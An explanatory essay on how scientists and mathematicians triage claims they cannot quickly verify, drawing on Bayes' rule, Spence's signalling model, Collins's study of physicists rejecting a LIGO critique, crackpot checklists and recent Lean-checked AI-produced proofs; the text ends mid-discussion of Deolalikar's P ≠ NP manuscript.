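# How experts triage unconventional work they cannot immediately verify

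## What is being decided when work cannot be checked?

Scientists, mathematicians and journal editors receive more claims than they can check, so they first have to decide from partial evidence which to read carefully, which to put off and which to reject. This decision is called triage, a term from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients before treating them. Verification comes later and usually takes far more work. It establishes that a result is correct by checking the proof, repeating the experiment or rerunning the analysis.

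The classic case is a specialist who opens a message from a stranger and finds a long proof of a famous conjecture. In *Resolutions*, the algebraic geometers Bhatt and Kollár (2026) reported that this happened to them in late 2026. A person who wished to remain anonymous sent them a proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, a decades-old open problem about replacing geometric shapes that have sharp points or self-crossings with smooth ones. The proof was about 4.5 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a suitably written proof. They ran the code, which took their computer several days, and posted the files for everyone else. Because Lean checked the proof, they hardly had to form a view of the sender.

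Most strangers send their work as ordinary mathematical prose. Four hundred pages of it would have taken Bhatt and Kollár months to work through, and they would first have had to guess whether it deserved the effort. Sometimes the conclusion alone shows that an argument is wrong. In *Mathematical Cranks, Information Overload, and Predicting the Pandemic*, David MacIver gives the example of squaring the circle. Mathematicians have proved it impossible, so a reader knows that any argument claiming to do it contains an error, even without finding the error. A reader can't dismiss a claimed proof of an open conjecture this way, because the conjecture may well be true and the stranger may have proved it.

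### Five decisions and what they cost

Triage happens at several points in a paper's life, and people often confuse it with the slower judgements that follow. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | What someone decides | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whether a piece of work gets a careful reading | Seconds to minutes of a reader's attention |
| Moderation | Whether a preprint server (a public archive that posts papers before peer review) will carry a paper; moderators do not review correctness | Minutes of a moderator's attention |
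| Desk rejection | Whether an editor refuses a paper before any outside reviewer reads it | Minutes to an hour or two of the editor's time |
| Full review | Whether outside experts, after reading the whole paper, recommend it | Hours to weeks of work for each reviewer, and often months of waiting for the author |
| Verification | Whether the result is correct | Anything from an hour of computing to years of human work |

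Triage can have stages. MacIver advises spending 30 seconds deciding whether a paper deserves another five minutes, then using those five minutes to decide whether to read it. Moderators and editors triage too, but their refusals also affect other people, who may never see the paper.

Reviewers can spend a long time on a full review and still not verify the work. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, told an online forum of Lean users that an expert committee in India had spent a year reviewing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and had found it correct. Fifteen minutes later the mathematician Patrick Massot replied that the error had been well known for years. If Massot was right, the committee made a false acceptance, meaning it accepted work that was wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting work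 that was sound or important, is a false rejection.

### When reading on is worth it

Let p be the probability that the work is right, V the value of the result if it is, and c the cost of reading. Reading on pays when

p × V > c, or equivalently when p > c / V.

An invented example illustrates the rule. A specialist receives claims to have proved famous conjectures, and one in 1,000 is right. Reading one properly takes 20 hours, and a correct proof is worth 5,000 hours of expert time to the field, so the threshold is 20 / 5,000, or 0.4%. If the specialist knows nothing else about a claim, its p is 0.1%. The specialist leaves it unread, because reading it would return five hours of value on average for 20 hours of work.

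The threshold is low enough that a claim with a 99% chance of being wrong would still be worth the 20 hours. A specialist who declines to read it is therefore making a much stronger judgement than "this is probably wrong". But p is the probability that this argument works, which can be tiny even when the conjecture is almost certainly true. MacIver separates the narrow conclusion (the theorem holds) from the full one ("I have proved it"), and only the full one matters for triage.

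The value of c should also reflect the other papers a reader gives up. If each manuscript takes 20 hours, a specialist with 200 free hours a year can read only ten, even if more clear the threshold. MacIver's rule of thumb accounts for this limit by having readers group what they receive and spend no more time on one item than they could spend on every equivalent item. Specialists constantly receive failed elementary proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they spend no time on any of them. If Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem in the 1990s, sent a three-page version, a colleague would set aside the day to read it. An unknown author's proof of something nobody else writes in about falls between these two cases. Such messages are rare enough that a specialist has time to glance at each.

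The sender does none of this work. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an October 2026 event at Caltech where participants were to try to solve open problems by prompting AI models, complains that mathematicians are left to verify the results, unpaid, for weeks and months afterwards. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describe the mathematical community as a filter that runs on a limited supply of human attention, and they expect mass-produced proofs to exhaust it. Their forecast may be too pessimistic where a machine can do the checking, but the arithmetic supports it where people must, because easier writing brings in more claims without shortening the 20 hours of checking.

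### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The figure of one in 1,000 is a base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be right. Historically, the base rate for claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis has been very low. Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that such proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

Two papers report how often AI systems solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four of 700 on its own, or about 0.6%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, the success rate was 3%, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

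These are rates per attempt, however, and a reader needs the rate per claim. *FrontierMath Erdős* counted only solutions that had passed formal verification, so mathematicians did not have to spend time on its failures. If someone sent out every attempt as a finished proof, 97% of what readers received would be failures. Filtering proofs before sending them can therefore matter as much as the ability of the person or AI that wrote them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, according to Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of the papers without code had been withdrawn over a sign error. That is under 1% of roughly 400, though retractions count only the mistakes that somebody has found. A specialist who applied the base rate for strangers' Riemann proofs to those papers would have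 been far too pessimistic.

A base rate is where the estimate starts, and cues move it. A cue is any feature a reader can see cheaply, such as the author's name, the style, the references or the layout. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right claims with the cue / share of wrong claims with the cue).

Suppose, in the invented example, that 80% of right claims show some cue and only 4% of wrong ones do. The ratio is 80 / 4, or 20, so seeing the cue raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, which puts p at about 2%. That is five times the threshold, so the specialist reads the paper.

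We can see the same thing by counting. Out of 100,000 claims, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The cue appears on 80 of the right ones and 3,996 of the wrong ones. Specialists in the field read all 4,076 papers with the cue and find the 80 good ones. They spend about 1,000 hours for each good paper they find, which is worth 5,000 hours. About 98% of the papers they read are still wrong, and nobody reads the 20 right claims that lack the cue.

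Now suppose wrong claims come to look better, until 60% of them show the cue. The ratio falls to 80 / 60, p is about 0.13%, and 20 hours of reading has an expected value of less than seven hours. The specialist stops reading, so all 100 right claims go unread, including the 80 that still show the cue. The cue stops being sufficient even earlier, once roughly a fifth of wrong claims show it, because it must multiply the odds by about four to lift p over the threshold.

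### Why a cue has to be hard to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out the general condition for hiring, where an employer can see an applicant's diploma but cannot see their ability in advance. He imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able group 1 and the more able group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

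If the bar is set at 1.5 units, a less able worker who clears it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available for doing nothing, and so doesn't go to school. A more able worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and does go. The diploma then separates the groups perfectly, as it would with any bar between 1 and 2, although education in this model makes nobody more productive. The diploma is useful to the employer only because education costs the less able group more. If that group could study at half price too, they would also end up with 1.25, so everyone would get the diploma and the employer would learn nothing from it.

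Spence used "signal" for any feature that applicants can alter, and "index" for one they cannot, such as age. In triage it is more useful to reserve "signal" for a cue that appears more often in good work than in bad. A cue can then stop being a signal even if the good work does not change, as happened in the invented example between 4% and 60%. Fluent technical prose is the obvious candidate for this, because anyone with a large language model (an AI system trained to produce and interpret text) can now produce it with almost no effort.

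Spence's condition concerns how much harder or more expensive a cue is for some authors to produce than for others. An expensive layout is useless for telling cranks from professors if both can equally afford it. A short, correct answer to a technical question can be an excellent cue, because it takes an author who understands the proof a few minutes and may be out of reach for one who does not.

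### The mistakes nobody sees

Readers find out about many of their false acceptances, because other people use the paper and may eventually find the error. They usually don't find out about their false rejections. MacIver uses hiring as an example. If the first screen lets through a weak candidate, the interview will catch the mistake, but if it rejects a strong one, the employer never learns of it. Readers likewise see the hours they lose on bad papers but not the good papers they miss, so their natural response is to tighten the screen further.

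In Spence's model, employers hire people, watch how they perform and correct their beliefs, which keeps those beliefs accurate. In a footnote, he considers applicants who stay out of a market altogether. Employers' beliefs about them go uncorrected because "No data are forthcoming", and Spence warned that discrimination could persist this way. Similarly, a specialist who never reads proofs from outsiders (authors without a known name, affiliation or record in the field) could go on believing that outsiders are always wrong, whether or not that was true.

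MacIver's remedy is to let a few randomly chosen rejects through to the next stage, which he had proposed but never seen anyone do. This looks practical for a journal that turns away many decent papers, but not for famous conjectures. In the invented example, with the cue still rare among wrong claims, the rejected pile holds about 96,000 papers, of which 20 are right. An auditor drawing at random would read about 4,800 papers, at 20 hours each, for every false rejection found.

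Differences between readers offer a more practical protection. MacIver filtered out the early news about COVID-19 but still prepared for the pandemic, because people he trusted had different filters and took it seriously. A reader who wrongly rejects a paper does little harm if another reader picks it up. But this works only to the extent that their filters differ. If every specialist relies on the same cue, they will all reject the same 20 papers.

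### Slow, costly and untestable

"Cannot verify" covers three situations, and the decision rule works less well in each than in the one before.

Some work can be checked, but only slowly. On 20 November 2026, two proofs of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann Hypothesis, appeared. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) compares them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced one with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. One independent checking program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four points: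 the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement rather than a lookalike, and several independent checkers accept it.

The other proof was a 940-page draft in prose by Alessandro Masullo. Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months, that it was "so far looking good", and that the plan had been to spend another year polishing it. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Other mathematicians had no quick way to check the draft, so they resorted to triage. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, admitted judging the draft by prior expectation and called doubt "a healthy position to take for any such claim". Persiflage also declined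 to take the AI-written error reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

Other work can be checked only by a long experiment. Reading alone cannot establish that a drug delays dementia by ten years; that takes a long trial with many patients. The rule then applies twice, first to the reading and then to the experiment, which requires a much higher p. If testing a claim worth 5,000 hours takes 2,000 hours of laboratory work, p must reach 40% before the test is worth running. For a paper at 2% after a first glance, the reading would have to turn up evidence that multiplied its odds by more than 30.

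The hardest work to triage is work that no agreed test can settle, such as a proposed definition, an interpretation of a historical text, or an argument about how future AI systems would behave. Specialists can read all of it and still disagree about whether it is right, or about what being right would mean. They can still estimate c, but p no longer refers to an event that anyone will observe. In practice, it becomes a guess about what other specialists will come to think. The cues also lose their basis, because nobody can learn that a cue appears on 80% of right claims and 4% of wrong ones without first knowing which past claims were right.

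## What do experts look at before deciding whether to read on?

In late 2010 a physicist sent the sociologist Harry Collins a recently published paper about LIGO, the American observatory that was trying to detect gravitational waves. LIGO sends laser light down long evacuated tubes to detect tiny changes in the distance it travels. The physicist, whom Collins calls "John Clapham", argued that this could never work, because the effect would appear only if the light passed through a material instead of a vacuum. If Clapham was right, an international programme costing about a billion dollars could not succeed.

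Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. He guessed that they would ignore the paper and used it to find out how they decide to ignore something. He reported the results in a 2011 working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, and a 2014 journal article, *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*.

### Ten physicists and one professional-looking paper

Clapham's paper did not look like a crank's work. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, the equations and figures were in order, and a physicist in the field told Collins that the paper was "professionally done". Collins emailed it to a dozen scientists working on gravitational-wave detection, and ten replied, including five very senior figures and three leading theorists. He told them he wanted to know what they did with papers like this one, not whether the argument was valid,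 and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it in an everyday email.

None of the ten planned to study the paper further, and only two would ask anyone else about it. Two had heard of the journal, *Progress in Physics*, and both knew it as a journal that published papers that could not get through ordinary refereeing. Nobody had heard of the paper, and one was certain of having heard of the author.

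Four respondents pointed to the references, which relied heavily on Clapham's own work and a few little-known journals. One called it a paper from "planet [Clapham], only lightly coupled to the rest of reality". Some looked the author up online and found too little outside fringe journals to justify more time. Several objected to the physics, writing that many experiments had shown light to travel at the same speed in every direction, or that the effects Clapham described would have turned up elsewhere long ago. But only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper at once on purely technical grounds. Years earlier he had calculated how interferometers respond to gravitational waves, and his answer disagreed with Clapham's. Collins observed that the calculation relied on premises Clapham disputed.

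Collins did not also send out a sound paper by an unknown author for comparison, so his results show which reasons physicists give but not which of those reasons separate good papers from bad. Papers also normally go unread. One respondent kept a folder of about 800 papers that looked worth reading but had gone unread for lack of time, and said that papers that look incorrect "certainly don't make the cut".

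The ten were right about the physics. LIGO's evacuated detectors picked up gravitational waves, and the team announced the discovery in 2016. But one correct judgment is weak evidence of how often such judgments are wrong, especially when the claim contradicted a century of experiments.

### What an outsider would need to know

Collins sorted the physicists' reasons into eight components. He argued that most depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside others and cannot fully write down.

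| Component of the judgement | What a reader needs in order to use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has directed the reader's attention to some journals and authors and away from others | The training |
| 2. Subtle features of style | A feel for how papers in the field normally sound |
| 3. The reader has never heard of the journal | Knowing which journals a specialist would have heard of |
| 4. The reader has never heard of the author | Knowing which authors a specialist would have heard of |
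| 5. The reader has never met this paper or similar ones by the author | Knowing what normally circulates in the field |
| 6. The author has achieved little in science | A standard for what counts as a normal record |
| 7. The same few names fill the journal and the references | Patience, and a sense of how much self-citation is usual |
| 8. The paper is a typical attack on relativity, a subject past its "sell-by date" | Knowing that physicists regard the question as closed |

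Collins used himself as "litmus paper", since he knew the community well but was not a physicist. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could conclude nothing from that because he did not know what he ought to have heard of. He could not use the first six components. The seventh looked more promising until a respondent pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. Only the eighth helped him. An experienced physicist from another field then searched for Clapham online and reported "no obvious red flags".

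Collins was worried about people with much less background than that. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. Specialists almost all agreed about that use of the drug, but a reader who followed Mbeki's advice would have found what looked like a real scientific controversy. To recognize the agreement, the reader would have needed to know how seriously specialists took the dissenting papers.

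The argument is strongest for the first two components. The others can partly be looked up, and some of the physicists did so with a search engine and the journal's website, but an outsider lacks a sense of what the results mean. Collins himself thought that experts could help non-experts judge better by explaining their criteria, and several scientists have tried to do this with checklists.

### Three checklists

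*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a joke scoring system for "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics". An author starts at −5 points and gains 3 for each logically inconsistent statement, 5 for each word in capital letters, 20 for naming something after themselves, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo and 50 for a theory with no testable predictions.

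These weights measure how much a person resembles a crank, not whether the person is wrong. A polite paper with one fatal contradiction scores −2, while a correct paper that compares its author to Galileo once scores 35.

In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll told would-be revolutionaries to learn the field, confront the obvious objections, and present their discovery completely and clearly. He explained that scientists apply a Bayesian prior to claims, whether or not they realise it, and that they use the second instruction as a filter. Suppose a cosmologist reads in an abstract that dark matter is unnecessary, and sees that the model conflicts with perturbation theory, a standard method of approximation. The cosmologist looks in the introduction for a paragraph that acknowledges the conflict and explains why the usual result does not apply,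 and discards the paper if there isn't one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), asked how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He accepted that the author's identity plays some role, but he left it out because of the danger of elitism and used only what a reader can infer from the text. He added two signs to the original ten in the comments. The table groups the main signs from all three lists, and Collins's components, by what they concern.

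| What the sign concerns | Examples | Can it bear on correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| The author | No known record (Collins); boasts of schooling or of years spent on the theory, comparisons with Einstein or Galileo (Baez) | Only as a statistical hint, since the same argument is equally right or wrong whoever wrote it |
| The presentation | No use of TeX, the standard program for typesetting mathematics; pages of textbook material; talk of deep philosophical implications (Aaronson); capital letters and "Einstien" (Baez) | Only as a statistical hint, and authors can easily fix it |
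| Engagement with earlier work | No use of earlier results, silence about the barriers that stopped other people (Aaronson); no reply to the obvious objection (Carroll); references mostly to the author and a small circle (Collins) | Indirectly, because an author who has not met an obstacle has probably not overcome it |
| The content | The argument would also prove something false, it contradicts an impossibility theorem, the "proof" fades into "seems to work", the methods look too weak (Aaronson); it contradicts a well-established experiment (Baez) | Yes, and sometimes conclusively |

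Two of the content signs can each be enough to show that a paper is wrong. One is that its argument would also prove something known to be false. For example, a problem called 3SAT asks whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once, and nobody knows a fast method that always answers it. With two variables per condition, the problem becomes 2SAT, which computers solve quickly. If a proof that 3SAT is slow would work equally well for 2SAT, the proof is wrong. The other sign is that the paper claims to do something already proved impossible, such as squaring the circle. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and later rejected papers without reading them if their claims violated that limit.

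Most of the other signs need judgement, and competent readers apply them differently. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists proved that a computer can always determine quickly whether a number is prime. A commenter on Aaronson's post said the correct proof showed three of his warning signs: no new idea, no building on earlier work, and methods too weak for the problem. Aaronson disagreed on all three. He saw a big new idea, a serious use of number theory, and a reason why nobody had thought of the approach before.

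He also listed not using TeX as a sign that "already catches at least 60%" of wrong breakthroughs, but gave no data for this. He named two exceptions, the quantum-computing pioneers David Deutsch and Lov Grover, and the first commenter added the mathematician Cliff Taubes.

No published test of any of the three lists seems to exist. A test would apply a list to papers already known to be right or wrong, then count the right ones it rejected and the wrong ones it passed. Mathematics would suit such a test because, as Aaronson noted, the truth comes out sooner or later. Mathematicians have recommended his signs even without such a test. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) presented them as a first screen, after failed claims that included a 2010 proof about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy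 to solve.

The closest thing to a test is Kelk and Devine's (2012) comparison of surface features in physics papers on arXiv, the preprint server most physicists use, and viXra, an open alternative set up in 2009. The arXiv authors in the sample always had a university or equivalent affiliation, while the viXra authors had one 35% of the time. The arXiv papers contained more references in total (521 to 230), but the viXra papers contained more numbered equations (559 to 481).

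By the odds rule, seeing an affiliation multiplies the odds that a paper comes from arXiv by 1 / 0.35, or a little under three, while the lack of one strongly suggests that it comes from viXra. Neither result measures correctness. The comparison is also partly circular, because arXiv restricts who may post, and authors without a university position are among the most likely to end up elsewhere. Clapham had an affiliation, equations and more than 50 papers on arXiv. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, reported that nearly all the papers arXiv rejects resemble ordinary science in appearance and style.

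### The JVG algorithm

In March 2026 several people asked Aaronson about the "JVG algorithm", named after its authors. Popular articles reported that it could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, with only 5,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, Aaronson began with the content.

The JVG algorithm modifies Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers. The key step of Shor's algorithm takes a number x and computes the remainder of x<sup>r</sup> after division by N, the number to be factored, for a huge range of values of r at once. JVG would instead compute all these remainders on an ordinary computer first and then load them into the quantum one. But the number of values grows exponentially with the length of N. For a 2,048-bit key there are more than 2<sup>2048</sup> of them, a number with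 over 600 digits, so no computer could finish the list. The method can look faster on tiny examples because the list is short.

Aaronson only then turned to signs that might have alerted a reader who knew nothing about quantum algorithms. The paper had appeared on Preprints.org instead of arXiv or one of the two archives that specialists in complexity and cryptography use, and he had seen "pretty much only crap" on other servers. Clickbait sites had spread the claim while reputable science news outlets ignored it. In the comments, the computer scientist William Gasarch suggested another sign, that the authors had named the algorithm after themselves, which would also add 20 points to their score on Baez's index. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum factoring, commented that they had fitted curves to results from very small numbers, a habit he associates with bad factoring papers.

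The comments also show the limits of these cues. One reader pointed out that French academics have to post their work on another server, HAL, and that mathematicians unhappy with a new arXiv language rule were looking at alternatives, so a real breakthrough could soon appear outside arXiv. Another asked whether hiding the hard work in a preliminary step was a well-known trick. Aaronson agreed that it was, but added that a different version of the idea does work. Two researchers used it in 2000 to speed up the quantum part of Shor's algorithm, and someone who rejected every paper with a large preliminary step would have rejected theirs.

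Aaronson collected these signs after he knew the answer, so the case cannot show how well they would have predicted it. His first objection doesn't depend on prediction, though, because anyone who knows how Shor's algorithm works can count the values of r and see that the method fails.

### "Without any regard whatsoever for the contents"

Collins quotes an open letter in which the editor of *Progress in Physics* complained that journals now reject papers "without any regard whatsoever for the contents of the paper". He granted that Clapham's supporters could fairly see his own study as confirming this. The complaint is too strong for these ten readers, since several objected to the claim itself, but it is nearly true of Clapham's argument, which almost none of them followed to the end. The readers knew they might be dismissing something valuable. One mentioned "missing an unknown Einstein",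 and another wrote that finding out whether Clapham had a grand insight would take an enormous effort. Collins and colleagues note that some sociologists see joke lists like Baez's as "degradation rituals", which humiliate the people they describe.

The best-known defence of rejecting work this way is *The Republic of Science* (1962), in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made plausibility the first test a scientific contribution has to pass. Without that test, he argued, journals would be overwhelmed by the work of cranks and bunglers. He applied the test to distinguished scientists too. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up impossibly large amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but they did not believe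 the results and saw no point in repeating the work. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by leaving it alone.

Polanyi had been on the losing side of such a judgement. During the First World War, in Hungary, he developed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules gather on a solid surface. He assumed that the surface could attract molecules through others already on it, so the gas built up in several layers. Leading scientists preferred the American chemist Irving Langmuir's picture of a single layer. When Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber thought it ignored what physicists knew about the forces between atoms. Quantum mechanics later explained the kind of force his theory needed. In a 1963 essay in the journal *Science*, he told this story and still defended the scientists who had rejected his theory. He argued that science needs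 a dominant view of how nature works and a strong presumption against any evidence that contradicts it.

He took the same position on Immanuel Velikovsky, whose 1950 bestseller *Worlds in Collision* claimed that a comet had passed close to the Earth in ancient times and then become the planet Venus. The Linda Hall Library recounts that astronomers were appalled because the physics was impossible and Macmillan, the leading American publisher of science books, had lent the book some standing by publishing it. Polanyi (1967), in *The growth of science in society*, held that scientists were right to reject the book on plausibility alone, and that they base such judgements on many subtle indications they cannot fully spell out. Steven Shapin, in the London Review of Books, describes how some philosophers and sociologists looked for standards that would prove Velikovsky wrong, while others worried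 that there might be none.

Polanyi's defence justifies having some filter. It is weaker as a defence of any particular rejection, because it would excuse Einstein's mistake about adsorption as readily as the astronomers' correct verdict on Velikovsky. Stefania Ruzsits Jha, a scholar of Polanyi's thought, explains that he admitted these judgements were fallible but expected scientists' shared knowledge to limit the errors. In the adsorption case, that shared knowledge caused the error, since Polanyi's critics all held the same mistaken view of atomic forces. Whole subjects can be wrongly dismissed in the same way. Physicists long regarded the foundations of quantum theory as barely respectable, and according to Collins and colleagues, journals wrongly dismissed the work of David Bohm and others. The historian David Kaiser has argued that research in this area later proved valuable to quantum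 computing. The case for a strict filter depends on how often such mistakes happen, which Polanyi did not estimate.

### Judging the people instead of the argument

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe and cannot judge the question directly. Specialists are in much the same position when a paper falls just outside their own field. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

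- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree
- what third parties think of each expert, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't assess the arguments, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considered this real but inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. He gave much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a coached witness can produce those without knowing the subject. On bias, he cited a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

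His most useful result concerns agreement. Let H be the claim, and suppose expert X believes it. When a second expert, Y, also believes it, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If each expert accepts 80% of true claims of some kind and 20% of false ones, one endorsement multiplies the odds that such a claim is true by four, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 16. But if expert Y simply copies expert X, Y endorses whatever X endorses, whether or not it is true, so Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

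Collins defended his small sample by arguing that physicists in a tightly knit field share a common view, so each reply represents the whole community. That is a good reason to stop at ten replies, but it also means they shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence against Clapham. The theorist who had done his own calculation added more evidence than another colleague who had never heard of the journal.

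Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because even a novice can check some predictions after the event, such as whether an eclipse was visible where and when an astronomer said it would be. Track records help least with the authors who most need a fair hearing. An outsider with a first paper has no track record, no endorsements and few credentials, so the reader has only the argument to go on, and is still deciding whether to spend time on it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about novices generally and doubts that such checks will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement.

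### "A run for their money"

Collins argued that a scientific community can justifiably reject a claim without proving its author wrong. A determined scientist can always find grounds for refusing to accept a refutation, so a community that waited for conclusive disproof would never finish with any claim. Instead, it can give an idea "a run for its money", a serious hearing for a limited period, and then move on. One senior theorist among his respondents kept considering attacks on relativity until the mid-1990s, decades after most physicists had stopped.

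He also separated the scientific question from the practical one. Funders could keep paying for LIGO without proof that Clapham was wrong. Collins suggested that if Clapham had to choose a policy without knowing which side of the dispute he would be on, even he would agree that one paper with this reception was not enough to redirect the programme.

One weakness of this triage is that whether a claim gets a hearing can depend on its author's reputation. Joseph Weber, the physicist whose disputed reports of gravitational waves gave rise to the field, made several unorthodox claims after physicists had rejected the first. They formally refuted him twice, once because his claims threatened LIGO's funding and once because neutrino physicists were willing to examine his ideas. Collins attributes this attention to Weber's established reputation. An unknown author with the same arguments would probably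 have received none. Even with his reputation, physicists ignored a paper Weber published in 1996.

Readers also didn't evaluate Clapham's paper on its own. They treated it as one more attack on relativity, and such attacks had already been evaluated. Judging a paper by its topic saves a great deal of time when the paper repeats an old argument, but a reader who stops at the topic will miss any new argument it contains.

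## How can an expert test a claim without checking all of it?

As a graduate student in 1985, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, but he had none. Fortnow tells this story in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch. He assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, but he has given up on fully understanding several celebrated theorems. For those, he relies on their authors and on other people who he hopes have read the proofs.

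Between dismissing a paper by its topic and checking every line, an expert can test parts of it. Six such checks are common.

| Check | What a failure means | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Compare some results with known ones | Those results are wrong, though others may be right | The author's methods probably work, unless the author copied the results |
| Derive a consequence already known to be false | The claim is wrong as stated, though the author may be able to repair it | Little, because wrong claims also have true consequences |
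| Ask whether the method would also prove something false | The argument is wrong, even if its conclusion is true | The argument avoids one common kind of error |
| Ask how it avoids a known impossibility result | The argument is wrong or the author has explained it badly | The usual reason for rejecting such claims does not apply |
| Find the new idea | Earlier attempts probably got just as far | The reader knows which pages to check first |
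| Question the author | The author may not understand the argument, or may not share the reader's terms | The author can probably defend the other steps too |

### Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had no degree. It listed about 120 results, almost all without proof. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had reportedly returned similar letters without comment.

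Hardy described how he read the letter in a 1936 lecture, *The Indian Mathematician Ramanujan*. He recognised some of the formulas. Others were definite integrals, a speciality of his, and he managed to prove them with more trouble than he expected. A third group defeated him completely, including this one:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2π</sup> / (1 + e<sup>−4π</sup> / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e<sup>2π/5</sup>

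A reader who can't prove this formula can still test it with a calculator. The terms on the left shrink so quickly that the first two are enough, and both sides come to 0.99813604. The two sides of a made-up formula would almost never agree to eight decimal places.

Hardy concluded that the baffling formulas must be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". His confidence also rested on the new formulas that he could prove only with effort, since a fraud could have copied only known formulas from a book.

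The letter also contained mistakes, and the worst were about prime numbers. Hardy later explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes was roughly what would hold if the Riemann zeta function, the function behind the Riemann Hypothesis, had no complex zeros. Mathematicians had already calculated several of these zeros, so they could tell the theory was wrong without finding the faulty step. Because the letter was a list of separate results, these errors did not affect the continued fractions. In a long proof, where each step depends on earlier ones, a single error can invalidate the conclusion.

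### An argument that proves too much

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent several specialists a manuscript of about 100 pages that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. He knew the literature and drew on real results from statistical physics and logic. Specialists took the paper seriously enough to discuss it in public, mostly on Richard Lipton's blog.

The argument concerned k-SAT, the version of 3SAT with k variables in each condition. In outline it had four steps:

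1. Take a random k-SAT problem and keep adding conditions. Beyond a certain density, the solutions split into a vast number of clusters, and getting from one cluster to another means changing a large share of the variables at once.
2. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find these solutions. A theorem in logic describes every fast algorithm as the repeated use of a simple rule, and Deolalikar argued that whatever such a process generates must have a short description.
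3. He argued that solutions split into clusters like these have no short description.
4. So no fast algorithm for k-SAT exists, and P ≠ NP.

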